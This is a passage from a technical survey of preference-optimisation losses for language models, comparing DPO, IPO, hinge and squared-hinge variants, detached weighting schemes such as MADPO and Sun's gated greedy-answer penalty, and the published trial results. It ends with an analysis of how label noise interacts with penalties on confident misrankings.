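Developers can choose among many curves besides the logistic one. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats preference training as a classification problem in which the model has to get the sign of the margin right. A loss that counted the errors would be flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent could not reduce it. Statisticians have long replaced the count with convex curves, which never bend downwards. The paper applies such curves to the relative margin, and each choice of curve $f(m)$ gives a preference-training method.

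The last three columns of the table give the pair weight for an easy pair, a mild error and a severe error. The losses differ in overall scale, so the useful comparison is within each row.

| Loss | $f(m)$ | Known as | $m=+2$ | $m=-1$ | $m=-6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | DPO | 0.12 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,1-m)$ | SLiC | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared hinge | $\max(0,1-m)^2$ | – | 0 | 4 | 14 |
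| Squared | $(m-1)^2$ | IPO | −2 | 4 | 14 |
| Exponential | $e^{-m}$ | – | 0.14 | 2.7 | 403 |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{m})^2$ | – | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.005 |

The hinge gives no weight to pairs that have reached its target, here a margin of 1, and the same weight to all others, whether they fall just short of the target or sit at −6. SLiC's hinge also appears without a reference model, for instance in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), where it acts on the absolute margin.

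The squared hinge also ignores pairs past the target, but below it the weight is twice the shortfall. The exponential loss's weight grows much faster, so the severe error gets about 150 times the weight of the mild one. The Savage loss's weight instead peaks at a margin of about −0.7 and falls towards zero as the margin becomes more negative, so pairs that the model has badly wrong get almost no weight. This makes the loss robust to outliers but also non-convex, although Tang and colleagues list it as convex.

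The quadratic penalty is a squared hinge with its target at zero instead of 1. Tang and colleagues require every loss curve to slope downwards at a margin of zero, and the penalty alone would fail this condition because it is flat there. DPO plus the penalty meets the condition because the DPO term contributes a slope of −0.5, and the combined loss is convex because both terms are.

The combined loss therefore belongs to the family, so a theorem of Tang and colleagues applies to it. Fitting a reward model with the combined loss and then finding the best policy for that reward, with the usual regularisation towards the reference model, gives the same policy as minimising the combined loss directly. The penalty thus preserves DPO's link between policy and reward, although it changes the reward wherever raters disagree. The theorem does not cover a penalty on the absolute margin, because that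 penalty depends on more than $m$.

Near zero, any smooth curve in the family looks like a parabola:

$$f(m) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,m + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,m^2$$

Tang and colleagues read the middle term as pushing the policy towards the preferred answer and the last term as pulling it back towards the reference model. The ratio of $f''(0)$ to the size of $f'(0)$ measures the strength of that pull at a given beta. It is 1/2 for the logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss, so DPO, which uses the logistic loss, needs a higher beta to keep the policy equally close to the reference model. In their summarisation trials, the different losses reached similar peak performance at different values of beta.

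The quadratic penalty raises this ratio from 0.5 to $0.5 + 4\lambda$ for small negative margins, or to 2.5 when $\lambda = 0.5$, and leaves it at 0.5 for positive margins. Close to the starting point, the penalty therefore works like a stronger beta that applies only when the margin moves in the wrong direction.

A squared penalty corrects small violations only weakly, because its slope shrinks with the violation. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024), which considers hinge and squared-hinge penalties in a different alignment method, warns that small violations are likely to be numerous and slow to disappear under a squared penalty. This matters less when the penalty is added to DPO, because the DPO term gives every misranked pair a weight of at least one half.

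### IPO and margins that are too large

The two squared losses in the table give misranked pairs identical weights but differ on easy pairs. Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) has a weight of −2 at a margin of +2, so training pushes that margin down.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, designed IPO to fix a weakness in how DPO treats correctly ranked pairs, rather than confident mistakes. Suppose 80% of people would prefer one answer to another, but the dataset contains only one rating, so the observed preference is 100%. Under Bradley–Terry, a preference of 100% requires an infinite difference in reward, so the policy with the lowest DPO loss gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of beta. DPO never gets that far in practice, but its weight on a correctly ranked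 pair shrinks without ever reaching zero.

IPO gives every pair the same finite target. In the original version, the policy's absolute margin should exceed the reference model's by $1/(2\beta)$ nats, and the loss is the squared distance from that target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

At a beta of 0.1, the target is five nats, which is a relative margin of 0.5. (The table's target of 1 is the same loss with beta rescaled.) A pair that has moved 30 nats in the right direction is 25 nats past the target, and one that has moved 20 nats in the wrong direction is 25 nats short of it, so training pulls the first down with the same weight as it pulls the second up.

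Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate the difference with two answers, where the first is always preferred and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. DPO drives the first answer's probability to 100% at any beta. IPO stops at $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, which is 62% at a beta of 1 and 99.3% at 0.1. They found the same pattern when they trained small policies with three answers for 18,000 steps. DPO's policy converged on a single answer at every setting, while IPO's stayed near the reference when beta was high. Both toy problems isolate the effect clearly, but neither involves a language model.

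The quadratic penalty is zero on correctly ranked pairs, so it doesn't stop DPO from continuing to push their margins up slightly. IPO stops increasing the margin once it reaches a target, and its gradient weight also grows without limit as errors become more severe. However, IPO uses the same target for every pair, which Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, argues can be too conservative for the more informative ones.

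Between IPO and the squared hinge lies a range of lopsided squares, which statisticians use to estimate expectiles. An expectile is a generalisation of the mean in which errors above and below the estimate count unequally. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) gives the loss for an error $u$. With $\varphi$ as a level between 0 and 1, it is

$$\ell_\varphi(u) = \begin{cases} \varphi\, u^2 & \text{if } u \ge 0 \\ (1-\varphi)\, u^2 & \text{if } u < 0 \end{cases}$$

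To apply the loss here, let $u$ be the margin minus its target. At $\varphi = 0.5$ the loss is half of IPO's, and as $\varphi$ approaches zero it becomes the squared hinge. At $\varphi = 0.1$ with a target of 1, the weights at margins of +2, −1 and −6 are −0.2, 3.6 and 12.6. The small negative weight at +2 means that training would still correct excessive margins, but only gently.

All these squared penalties are known to be sensitive to outliers. *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric location-scale models* (2023) describes the asymmetric squared loss as easier to compute with than its linear counterpart, because it is smooth everywhere, but less robust to outliers. The gradient of a quadratic penalty is ten times as large for a pair with a margin of −60 as for one at −6, while the gradient of a linear penalty is the same for both. The linear penalty is therefore safer if the outlier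 is a pair with the wrong label.

### A result from ranking classifiers

The most direct support for the squared one-sided shape comes from outside preference training. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers that should score positive examples above negative ones. Such classifiers are usually measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Training pairs positive examples with negative ones and applies a loss to the difference in their scores, much as DPO applies one to the margin.

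The theorem states that, among the logistic, exponential, squared, hinge and squared-hinge losses, only the squared hinge gives no gradient to pairs that have reached the target and weights the others in proportion to their shortfall. The proof differentiates the five losses and compares the results. It is correct, but it doesn't show that the squared hinge is the best possible shape, because it considers only these five losses and two properties that seem desirable.

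The argument for those properties starts from a batch in which every pair falls short of the target. The hinge then weights all pairs equally, so the update depends only on the average gradient of the positive examples and that of the negative ones, not on which examples are most wrong. If the average direction does little to correct the worst errors, the hinge has no other way to correct them. The squared hinge adds a term that depends on which examples are most wrong.

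The experiments covered eight image tasks and eight text tasks with four models. One was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model that the researchers turned into a classifier. The squared hinge had the highest average AUC in 18 of 25 model-task combinations, but in two of those 18 it beat ordinary cross-entropy, which scores examples one at a time, by only 0.02 points.

The Qwen results are the most informative here because they include the logistic loss that DPO uses. When pairwise training started immediately, the squared hinge beat the logistic loss by an average of 6.2 points over the eight text tasks, but it beat the two-sided squared loss by only 0.7 points. The plain hinge also ignores easy pairs, yet its AUC on one inference task was 70.9%, against 86.9% for the squared hinge. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from weights that grow with the error. This is encouraging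 for the quadratic penalty, which adds that property to DPO.

However, there are several reasons to doubt that it carries over. The advantage over the logistic loss shrank to 2.2 points when a short phase of cross-entropy training came first. DPO normally begins after supervised fine-tuning, and all its relative margins start at zero, so it has no severe errors to correct at the start. The researchers also tuned the squared hinge's target, between 0.1 and 0.6 for Qwen, whereas the penalty's target is zero. In a small simulation with a very poor starting point, the squared hinge reached an AUC of only 0.62, compared with 0.60 for the hinge and 0.91 for cross-entropy.

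Part of the theory depends on how the pairs are formed. AUC training pairs each positive example in a batch with each negative one, so $B$ positives and $B$ negatives yield $B^2$ overlapping pairs. Chen, Yang and colleagues show that the random variation between batches, which can help training escape from a bad region, may then shrink in proportion to $1/B^2$ instead of the usual $1/B$. Preference pairs normally come one per prompt and don't overlap, so this problem shouldn't arise.

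The biggest difference from classification is that a language model can get better at ranking stored pairs while the answers it writes get worse, as the Pythia experiment showed. A classifier outputs only scores, so a better ranking makes it a better classifier.

### A penalty on the margin or a weight taken from it

A description such as "weighted by the squared margin" can refer to either a true margin penalty or a detached weight. In a true margin penalty, the gradient flows through the margin, and raising the margin reduces the penalty. With a detached weight, the code computes a number from the margin and then treats it as a constant, so it scales the gradient of some other loss but has no gradient of its own.

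Detaching a loss multiplier from the gradient changes the weight each pair receives. Suppose a developer multiplies the DPO loss of every misranked pair by $1+|m|$. If the factor is detached, the pair's weight in the gradient is $(1+|m|)\,\sigma(-m)$. If the gradient also flows through the factor, the product rule adds the DPO loss itself to that weight.

| Relative margin | Quadratic penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Detached factor | Factor with gradient |
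|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.73 | 1.46 | 2.78 |
| −3 | 3.95 | 3.81 | 6.86 |
| −6 | 7.00 | 6.98 | 12.99 |

The detached factor contains no square, but it produces almost the same gradient as the quadratic penalty, because squaring the margin inside a penalty makes the gradient grow only in proportion to the error. Forgetting to detach the factor nearly doubles the gradient. A detached factor of $1+m^2$ would make the gradient grow with the square of the error, giving a weight of about 37 at a margin of −6.

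*SLIME* (2026) proposes a loss for which this matters. It multiplies a hinge on the absolute margin by a sigmoid of the same margin:

$$\lambda_d\, \max(0,\, m_h - \Delta_\theta)\; \sigma\big(-\kappa(\Delta_\theta - m_s)\big)$$

The loss reaches zero at $m_h$, the sigmoid is centred at $m_s$, and $\kappa$ sets its steepness. The paper describes the sigmoid as a gate that concentrates training on the region between the two margins. With settings invented for illustration ($m_h = 1$, $m_s = 0$ and the other constants at 1), the formula as written gives a gradient weight of 1.12 at an absolute margin of −1 and 1.01 at −6, so the mild error gets slightly more weight. If the sigmoid were detached from the gradient, the weights would be 0.73 and 1.00, and the severe error would get more weight.

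The two designs have little in common when the weight multiplies a loss on a different answer, as in Sun's penalty on a third answer. If the weight is detached, only the DPO term and side effects on shared parameters can change the probabilities of the pair's own answers. Without detachment, raising the pair's margin would also reduce the loss, and the method would partly be a margin penalty.

Rho's method, MADPO, is detached by construction. Rho first trains a separate reward model on the preference pairs and freezes it. The reward model's margin $h$ on each pair then determines a factor that multiplies the policy's DPO loss:

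$$\frac{\sigma(c\,h)}{\sigma(h)}$$

The coefficient $c$ is above 1 for small margins and below 1 for large ones. When the reward model agrees with the label, the factor gives more weight to pairs with a narrow margin and less to obvious ones. The factor would grow very large when $h$ is large and negative. If $c$ were 0.5, it would be about 19 at $h = -6$ and about 22,000 at $h = -20$. Rho therefore sets the factor to 1 below a negative threshold, partly because such pairs may be mislabelled. MADPO thus reduces to plain DPO where a quadratic penalty has the largest gradient.

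MADPO's factor comes from a frozen model, so it stays the same throughout training, and a pair with extra weight keeps it even after the policy has learned the preference. A quadratic penalty instead depends on the policy's current margin, so it shrinks to zero as the policy corrects the error.

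## What published trials found

No published trial appears to have added a squared one-sided penalty on a pair's own margin, relative or absolute, to the DPO loss and compared the result with plain DPO. Among the closest trials, two apply a squared hinge to margins but use it as the whole loss, and Sun keeps the DPO loss but adds a penalty that lowers the probability of a third answer when the policy misranks the pair.

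Convenience may explain part of the gap. *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a common training tool, lists the plain hinge and IPO's squared loss as built-in alternatives to the logistic loss, so researchers can compare these losses by changing one setting. Some work, such as *FocalPO* (2025), does the opposite and focuses training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

### Squared hinges as the whole loss

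Tang and colleagues came closest to a direct test. One of the six losses they trained with was the squared hinge on the relative margin, with a target of 1 instead of the quadratic penalty's 0. They trained T5 models (an older family of language models) with fewer than a billion parameters to write summaries.

In the first experiment, a preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled all the pairs and later judged the trained policies. The researchers trained policies with each loss at several values of beta for 20,000 steps and scored a checkpoint every 2,000 steps by how often the judge preferred its summaries to those of a fixed, strong policy. With every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point, peaking at about the same height and distance. The two squared losses peaked at a beta of about 1 and most of the others at about 10. The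 exponential loss looked slightly better than the rest, but Tang and colleagues caution that the difference may be noise.

The second experiment used the original human labels and the language model PaLM-2 to judge 2,000 summaries. All six losses did best with beta between 0.1 and 1, and at 0.1 they performed about equally well against one another.

This is the best available evidence on the shape of the loss, because beta was tuned separately for each shape. The first experiment was also a favourable test of severity weighting. The same model supplied the labels and did the judging, so a badly misranked pair was probably a real error by the judge's standard and not a labelling mistake, and any large benefit from squaring large errors should have appeared there. However, all relative margins start at zero, and the paper doesn't report how many ever fell far below it. If few did, there were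 few confident mistakes for the squared hinge and the logistic loss to treat differently.

A second trial used a target much closer to zero. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* proposes a method called AOT, which compares whole batches instead of single pairs. In the paired version, the training code separately sorts the batch's absolute margins under the policy and under the reference model, then subtracts one sorted list from the other, rank by rank. The loss applies to these differences.

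Sorting can hide a confident mistake. Suppose a batch contains two pairs with margins of −3 and +5 under the reference model, and +6 and −2 under the policy. The second pair's margin has moved seven nats in the wrong direction. After sorting, the code compares −2 with −3 and +6 with +5, so both comparisons show an improvement of one nat and no error.

The researchers tried three curves on these differences with the 7-billion-parameter model Merlinite-7B, and the logistic curve gave better AlpacaEval scores than the squared hinge or the two-sided square. The settings probably explain much of this result. Beta was 0.01 throughout, but it multiplies the difference in the logistic loss and sets the target in the squared hinge. The squared hinge's slope therefore fell to zero once a difference reached 0.01 nats, which is a 1% change in the odds between two answers. At the same beta, the logistic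 loss keeps more than half of its initial slope after an improvement of 100 nats.

In effect, the AOT trial tested something close to the quadratic penalty without the DPO term. A policy that starts as a copy of the reference model has almost nothing to learn from that penalty alone. The paper warns that a squared hinge with a target of zero could produce a policy that never does better than the reference, and it adds a positive target for that reason, but the target of 0.01 nats is barely above zero. The result is a good argument for keeping the DPO term, but it is little evidence of what a squared penalty would add to it.

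### A gated penalty on a third answer

Sun observes that the answers in a preference dataset often come from other models, so the policy may rarely write anything like the rejected answer. If so, making that answer less likely changes little for users. Sun therefore penalises the reference model's own greedy (most probable) answer to each prompt, which the policy probably would write. The reference model generates these answers once, before training. For each pair, the training code then takes five steps.

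1. It computes the ordinary DPO loss on the preferred and rejected answers.
2. It computes the policy's absolute margin $\Delta_\theta$ and detaches it from the gradient.
3. It sets a weight $w$, which is zero if $\Delta_\theta$ is zero or positive. If $\Delta_\theta$ is negative, the weight depends on its size, and in the best version $w = -\Delta_\theta$.
4. It computes a penalty on the greedy answer, which is larger when the policy gives that answer a higher probability.
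5. It adds $\lambda w$ times this penalty to the DPO loss.

The penalty that worked best, SimNPO, comes from research on making models forget selected data. It depends on $a$, the policy's average log-probability per token for the greedy answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pen}} = -\frac{2}{\beta_p} \log \sigma(-\beta_p\, a - \gamma_p)$$

The constants $\beta_p$ and $\gamma_p$ are separate from DPO's beta. For Llama, the best setting was 1 for both constants and for lambda.

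The entanglement pair has an absolute margin of −2.5, so its weight is 2.5. Suppose the reference model's greedy answer to the same prompt has an average log-probability $a$ of −0.3 per token, an invented but plausible figure. The penalty is then 2.21, and multiplying it by the weight adds 5.5 to a DPO loss of 0.64. At these settings, the penalty's slope with respect to $a$ is $2\sigma(a+1)$, which falls from 1.34 at $a = -0.3$ to 0.54 at $a = -2$, so the penalty has a weaker effect as the greedy answer becomes less likely.

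Sun trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on preference pairs from the UltraFeedback family and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0. The baselines were DPO, SimPO and AlphaDPO, a variant in which the required reward margin varies from pair to pair.

| Model | Method | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 39.49 | 41.84 | 1,909 |
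| | SimPO | 37.65 | 44.01 | 1,763 |
| | AlphaDPO | 33.05 | 41.48 | 1,675 |
| | DPO with reference-greedy penalty | 47.57 | 46.35 | 2,057 |
| Gemma-2-9B | DPO | 70.40 | 66.90 | 1,900 |
| | SimPO | 66.12 | 73.08 | 1,754 |
| | AlphaDPO | 65.32 | 74.90 | 1,682 |
| | DPO with reference-greedy penalty | 73.76 | 78.22 | 1,970 |

On the length-controlled measure, the penalty beat DPO by 4.5 points with Llama and 11.3 with Gemma. DPO was a weak baseline on Gemma, where both other methods beat it by at least six points. The penalty beat the best baseline for each model by 2.3 points with Llama and 3.3 with Gemma.

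These gains are probably slightly overstated. Sun chose the penalty's settings by their AlpacaEval 2.0 scores, which are also the reported results, and describes no comparable search for the baselines. On Llama, the five best settings scored between 43.52 and 46.35. All five beat DPO, but the lowest scored below SimPO. On Gemma, all five beat every baseline, so that result is more robust.

The form of the penalty on the greedy answer mattered a good deal. On Llama, SimNPO reached 46.35 and a related penalty called NPO reached 43.94. A third, token-level unlikelihood, reached only 41.36, slightly worse than DPO with no penalty. Unlikelihood adds $-\log(1-p)$ for each token of the greedy answer, where $p$ is the token's probability. Its slope with respect to the token's log-probability is $p/(1-p)$, which is 1 for a token at 50% and 99 for a token at 99%. It may have done badly because it pushes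 hardest against the tokens the policy is most confident in, many of which are word endings and common grammar.

None of these runs applied the penalty to every pair, so the trial doesn't show that the gate itself was useful. A penalty on all greedy answers might have done as well or better. The paper also doesn't report how many pairs each policy misranked after training. A policy could score higher on AlpacaEval because its usual answers changed, while still ranking the stored pairs as badly as before.

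A greedy answer can also be good. On the entanglement prompt, the reference model might well produce a clear explanation for a child, and the method would still make that answer less likely because the policy ranks the textbook definition above the coins. Sun acknowledges that the method needs a way to tell harmful greedy answers from acceptable ones, and that nobody has yet checked how the method affects reasoning, factual accuracy or safety.

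### Whether squaring the weight helped

Sun also compared four formulas for the weight, using Llama. This is the only published test of severity weighting under a gate of this kind. The table also lists the weight each formula gives to the entanglement pair and to a pair with an absolute margin of −47 nats. For this model, 47 nats is one standard deviation of the reference margins Yang and colleagues measured.

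| Weight when $\Delta_\theta < 0$ | At −2.5 | At −47 | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 47.27 | 45.16 |
| Square root | 1.6 | 6.9 | 45.95 | 44.17 |
| Linear | 2.5 | 47 | 47.57 | 46.35 |
| Quadratic | 6.25 | 2,209 | 45.27 | 45.12 |

The constant weight uses the gate but ignores how wrong the ranking is. It accounted for 3.3 of the 4.5 points gained over DPO, and linear weighting added the other 1.2. Squaring gave no benefit over the constant weight.

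Sun concludes that compressing or amplifying the margin works less well than keeping the weight proportional to it. The scores don't quite fit that conclusion. The four weights raise the size of the margin to the powers 0, ½, 1 and 2, and the scores in that order fall, rise and fall again. If compression were harmful, the constant weight (power 0), which compresses the most, should have scored lower than the square root, but it scored higher.

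Noise is a simpler explanation. The whole range is 2.2 points, and changing $\gamma_p$ from 1 to 0 with everything else fixed lowered the linear version's score by 1.2 points, about as much as switching from linear to quadratic changed it. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* reports a standard deviation of 2.35 points in DPO's AlpacaEval score across four runs of training and evaluating Merlinite-7B. It used a different judge and model from Sun's, but a gap of one or two points between single runs is weak evidence.

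The comparison also confounds the penalty's shape with its strength. Sun's formula uses the absolute margin in raw nats, summed over tokens, and the paper mentions no rescaling. With the same lambda, the quadratic version would be 47 times as strong as the linear one on the pair with a margin of −47. The paper reports the best lambda for the linear weight but not whether lambda was tuned separately for the quadratic weight.

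Even the linear version of the penalty is strong. For that pair at the first training step, with a greedy answer of 300 tokens and an average log-probability of −0.3, the penalty's slope at the best Llama settings is about 0.21 for each token of the greedy answer. DPO's slope with a beta of 0.1 is 0.05 for each token of the preferred and rejected answers. The quadratic weight would raise the penalty's slope to nearly 10 per token, so a handful of such pairs could dominate a batch.

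The comparison is also weak evidence about a penalty on the pair's own margin, because Sun's detached weight acts only on the third answer. If the results did carry over, the linear row would be the closest match to a true quadratic penalty, whose gradient grows in proportion to the error. That row has the highest score, which is at most mildly encouraging.

### An earlier version on a smaller model

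Sun first tried the idea in 2025, in a one-person course project. Sun fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on example conversations and then trained it on about 60,000 UltraFeedback preference pairs. A 70-billion-parameter reward model scored answers from each trained model and from the fine-tuned starting model, and the answer with the higher score won.

DPO won 75.9% of these comparisons. Three versions with a penalty on the reference model's greedy answer won between 89.0% and 89.8%. The best of the three, which used unlikelihood, won 87.9% with only 8,000 pairs. When Sun followed unlikelihood training with a further round of DPO, the win rate rose to 97.7%.

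These gains are far larger than those on Llama and Gemma, and there are good reasons to discount them. A single reward model judged every comparison, with no correction for length, and Sun notes that the penalised models may have learned a style that this reward model scores highly. The 97.7% model also had more training than the DPO baseline, and there is no run with two rounds of plain DPO to compare it with. SimPO won only 54% to 69% of its comparisons, which Sun attributes to limited tuning. On the larger models a year later, SimPO beat DPO on the length-controlled measure, and unlikelihood went from the best of the three penalties to the worst.

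Of Sun's two trials, only the project has any evidence on ranking. DPO shifted the rewards on the preference pairs only slightly, and the penalised model had fewer negative rewards. However, that model also had an extra round of DPO, so the penalty may not explain the difference.

The project includes four weight formulas, but the results don't compare the linear, square-root and quadratic ones. Sun also scaled the margins to between −1 and 1 before computing the weight, and squaring a number in that range reduces its magnitude. A margin of −0.5 gets a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5, and a margin of −0.1 gets 0.01 instead of 0.1. Squaring still gives the worst pairs more weight than the mild ones, but it weakens the penalty overall, whereas squaring margins in raw nats makes the penalty much stronger.

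The fourth formula was an expectile weight, equal to $(1-\zeta)\,r^2$ for misranked pairs and $-\zeta\, r^2$ for correctly ranked ones, where $r$ is the scaled margin. The negative weight reverses the penalty, so training makes the greedy answer more likely when the policy ranks the pair correctly. Sun tried this weight with the simplest penalty, which lowers the greedy answer's log-probability directly. The symmetric setting, $\zeta = 0.5$, did better at a penalty strength of 10, and the asymmetric setting, $\zeta = 0.1$, did better at a strength of 1. Because the better setting changed with the penalty strength, the result gives little guidance on how one-sided a penalty should be.

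The simplest penalty multiplies the weight by the greedy answer's log-probability, which is negative. The printed formula has no instruction to detach the weight. Without detaching, a larger weight would lower the loss, so the gradient would push the policy to rank the pair even more wrongly. The 2026 version detaches the weight explicitly.

### Hinge losses in a small model

A plain hinge loss gives every pair below its target margin the same weight, so trials using it can test a one-sided penalty without severity weighting. Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for three epochs with several losses. They tested the resulting models on the first version of AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 judge compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model.

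| Loss | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no preference training | 32.92 | 16.39 |
| DPO | 34.41 | 15.02 |
| DPO with a hinge | 34.60 | 16.37 |
| APO-zero | 34.02 | 15.68 |
| APO-zero with a hinge | 36.02 | 17.07 |
| DPO loss cut off below a threshold | 31.11 | 13.91 |

APO-zero treats the two answers separately, raising the implicit reward of the preferred one and lowering that of the rejected one. Replacing the smooth curve with a hinge improved both DPO and APO-zero on both measures. The gains were 0.2 to 2 points, and each score had a standard deviation of about 1.7. After the correction for length, DPO with a hinge only matched the model before preference training. Yao and colleagues say they did little tuning.

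They attribute the gains to the hinge ignoring pairs the model has already learned, many of which they think favour the longer answer. In the same paper, however, with beta at 0.1, the log-ratios rarely reached the hinge's threshold even late in training, so most examples kept their full gradient and the hinge behaved much like the smooth loss. This makes it doubtful that ignoring learned pairs explains much of the gains.

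The loss in the last row is closer to a test of a gate by itself. It subtracts a small constant from the DPO loss and sets anything below zero to zero. Pairs whose DPO loss is above the constant keep their ordinary gradient, and well-ranked pairs get none. This loss scored 3.3 points below DPO and did worse than the starting model. Yao and colleagues suggest that a small model still needs the easy pairs to learn from. If they are right, this favours adding a penalty to DPO over replacing DPO with a one-sided loss, because the model can still learn from pairs that the penalty ignores.

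### The two-sided squared loss

The strongest result for a squared loss comes from Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters to summarise text, using either the logistic loss of DPO or the squared loss of IPO, and had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare the summaries with those of the starting model. Both losses improved the model at a similar rate at first. The logistic version peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the squared version maintained its performance for the rest of training.

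IPO's advantage, however, comes from penalising margins that are too large, which the one-sided quadratic penalty does not do. By the last batch, DPO had widened the log-probability gap between the two answers by an average of 73 nats relative to the reference model, compared with 4.7 nats for IPO. At DPO's beta of 0.1, its 73 nats correspond to a relative margin of about +7.3. These pairs were ranked correctly by a wide margin, so a one-sided penalty would have been zero and would not have stopped the collapse.

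The paper's theory leads to the same conclusion. Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained policy can be from an ideal one, and the bound tightens as the loss's curvature (the rate at which its slope changes with the margin) increases. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, the logistic loss has little curvature at large margins, and the squared hinge is curved only below its target. Agarwal and colleagues did not train with the squared hinge. By this measure, adding the quadratic penalty to DPO with $\lambda = 0.5$ raises the curvature at a margin of −6 from 0.002 to about 1, but leaves it at 0.0007 at +7.3.

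The trial also tested the squared loss with and without the reference model in the margin. Including it gave consistently better summaries, although the difference was small.

It is unclear how far IPO's advantage extends beyond this task. Tang and colleagues, who also trained on summaries, found similar peaks for the two losses, but this does not rule out one of them collapsing later. In Tang's first experiment the logistic loss peaked at a beta of about 10, whereas Agarwal and colleagues tried nothing above 1. A larger beta might have delayed the collapse, though 0.1 was the best of the three values Agarwal and colleagues tried for the logistic loss.

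*Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* compares IPO with DPO on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all trained on UltraFeedback and judged by Llama-3-70B. IPO scored higher on Merlinite-7B (43.1% against 36.8%), lower on OpenHermes (15.5% against 17.9%), and within half a point of DPO on the other three. When GPT-4 judged the Merlinite models instead, IPO's lead shrank to 0.3 points. IPO's squared loss doesn't seem to have a reliable advantage in ordinary short runs.

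### The trials side by side

In the table, "whole loss" means that the listed shape replaced DPO's logistic loss, and "added" means that the DPO loss stayed in place.

| Trial | What the loss penalised | Gate | Shape | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Relative margin, whole loss | Margin below 1 | Squared | T5, under 1B | Same peak as the logistic loss, at a different beta |
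| *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* | Differences between sorted margins, whole loss | Difference below 0.01 nats | Squared | Merlinite-7B | Worse than the logistic loss |
| Sun, 2026 | Reference model's greedy answer, added | Absolute margin below 0 | Linear best of four | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B | 46.35% against 41.84% for DPO; 78.22% against 66.90% |
| Sun's 2025 project | Reference model's greedy answer, added | Scaled absolute margin below 0, except with expectile weights | Several, not compared | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 89% to 90% against 75.9% for DPO |
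| Yao and colleagues | Relative margin, whole loss | Margin below a positive target | Linear | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 34.60% against 34.41% for DPO |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Relative or absolute margin, whole loss | None | Two-sided square | T5, 770M | Stable where the logistic loss collapsed |

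## When the label, not the model, is wrong

A large negative margin means the policy strongly disagrees with the label. The quadratic penalty treats every such disagreement as the policy's mistake and penalises larger ones more heavily. But annotators misclick, misread long answers and pick at random between answers of equal quality, and language models used as judges have biases. If the policy confidently ranks a mislabelled pair correctly, the penalty gives that pair more weight than almost any other and trains the policy to adopt the error. This is the main objection to the penalty, and how serious it is depends on how many disagreements come from bad labels.

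### How often the label is at fault

Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of labels that are wrong and $a$ the share of pairs on which the policy favours the answer that really is better. The policy and the label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent, the label alone is wrong on a share $a\varepsilon$ of pairs and the policy alone on a share $(1-a)(1-\varepsilon)$, so

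$$P(\text{label wrong} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{a\,\varepsilon}{a\,\varepsilon + (1-a)(1-\varepsilon)}$$

If 10% of labels are wrong and the policy is right on 90% of pairs, the policy disagrees with a wrong label on 9% of pairs and with a correct label on another 9%, so half of all disagreements are label errors. If the policy is right on only 60% of pairs, those figures become 6% and 36%, and label errors make up 14% of disagreements.

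| Policy is right on | 5% of labels wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of pairs | 7% | 14% | 27% |
| 75% of pairs | 14% | 25% | 43% |
| 90% of pairs | 32% | 50% | 69% |

Label errors are the majority of disagreements exactly when the labels are wrong more often than the policy is.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because difficult pairs probably mislead both the annotator and the policy. When both are wrong they agree, so the pair isn't counted as a disagreement. If a policy that is right on 60% of pairs shares its error with the label on 8% of all pairs, instead of the 4% that independence implies, label errors fall from 14% of disagreements to 6%. The break-even point doesn't move, because shared errors remove the same amount from both terms. But if annotators and policy both favour long answers, the resulting errors never appear as disagreements, so no rule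 based on the margin will find them.

The objection is stronger when the model is confident. Suppose $\sigma(m)$ were an accurate estimate, made before seeing the label, of the chance that the preferred answer is better. If 10% of labels were wrong, the label would be wrong in 23% of disagreements at a margin of −1, 69% at −3 and 98% at −6. At −2.2, the label and the model would be equally likely to be wrong. A quadratic penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ multiplies DPO's pair weight by seven at −6, where nearly every disagreement would be a labelling error.

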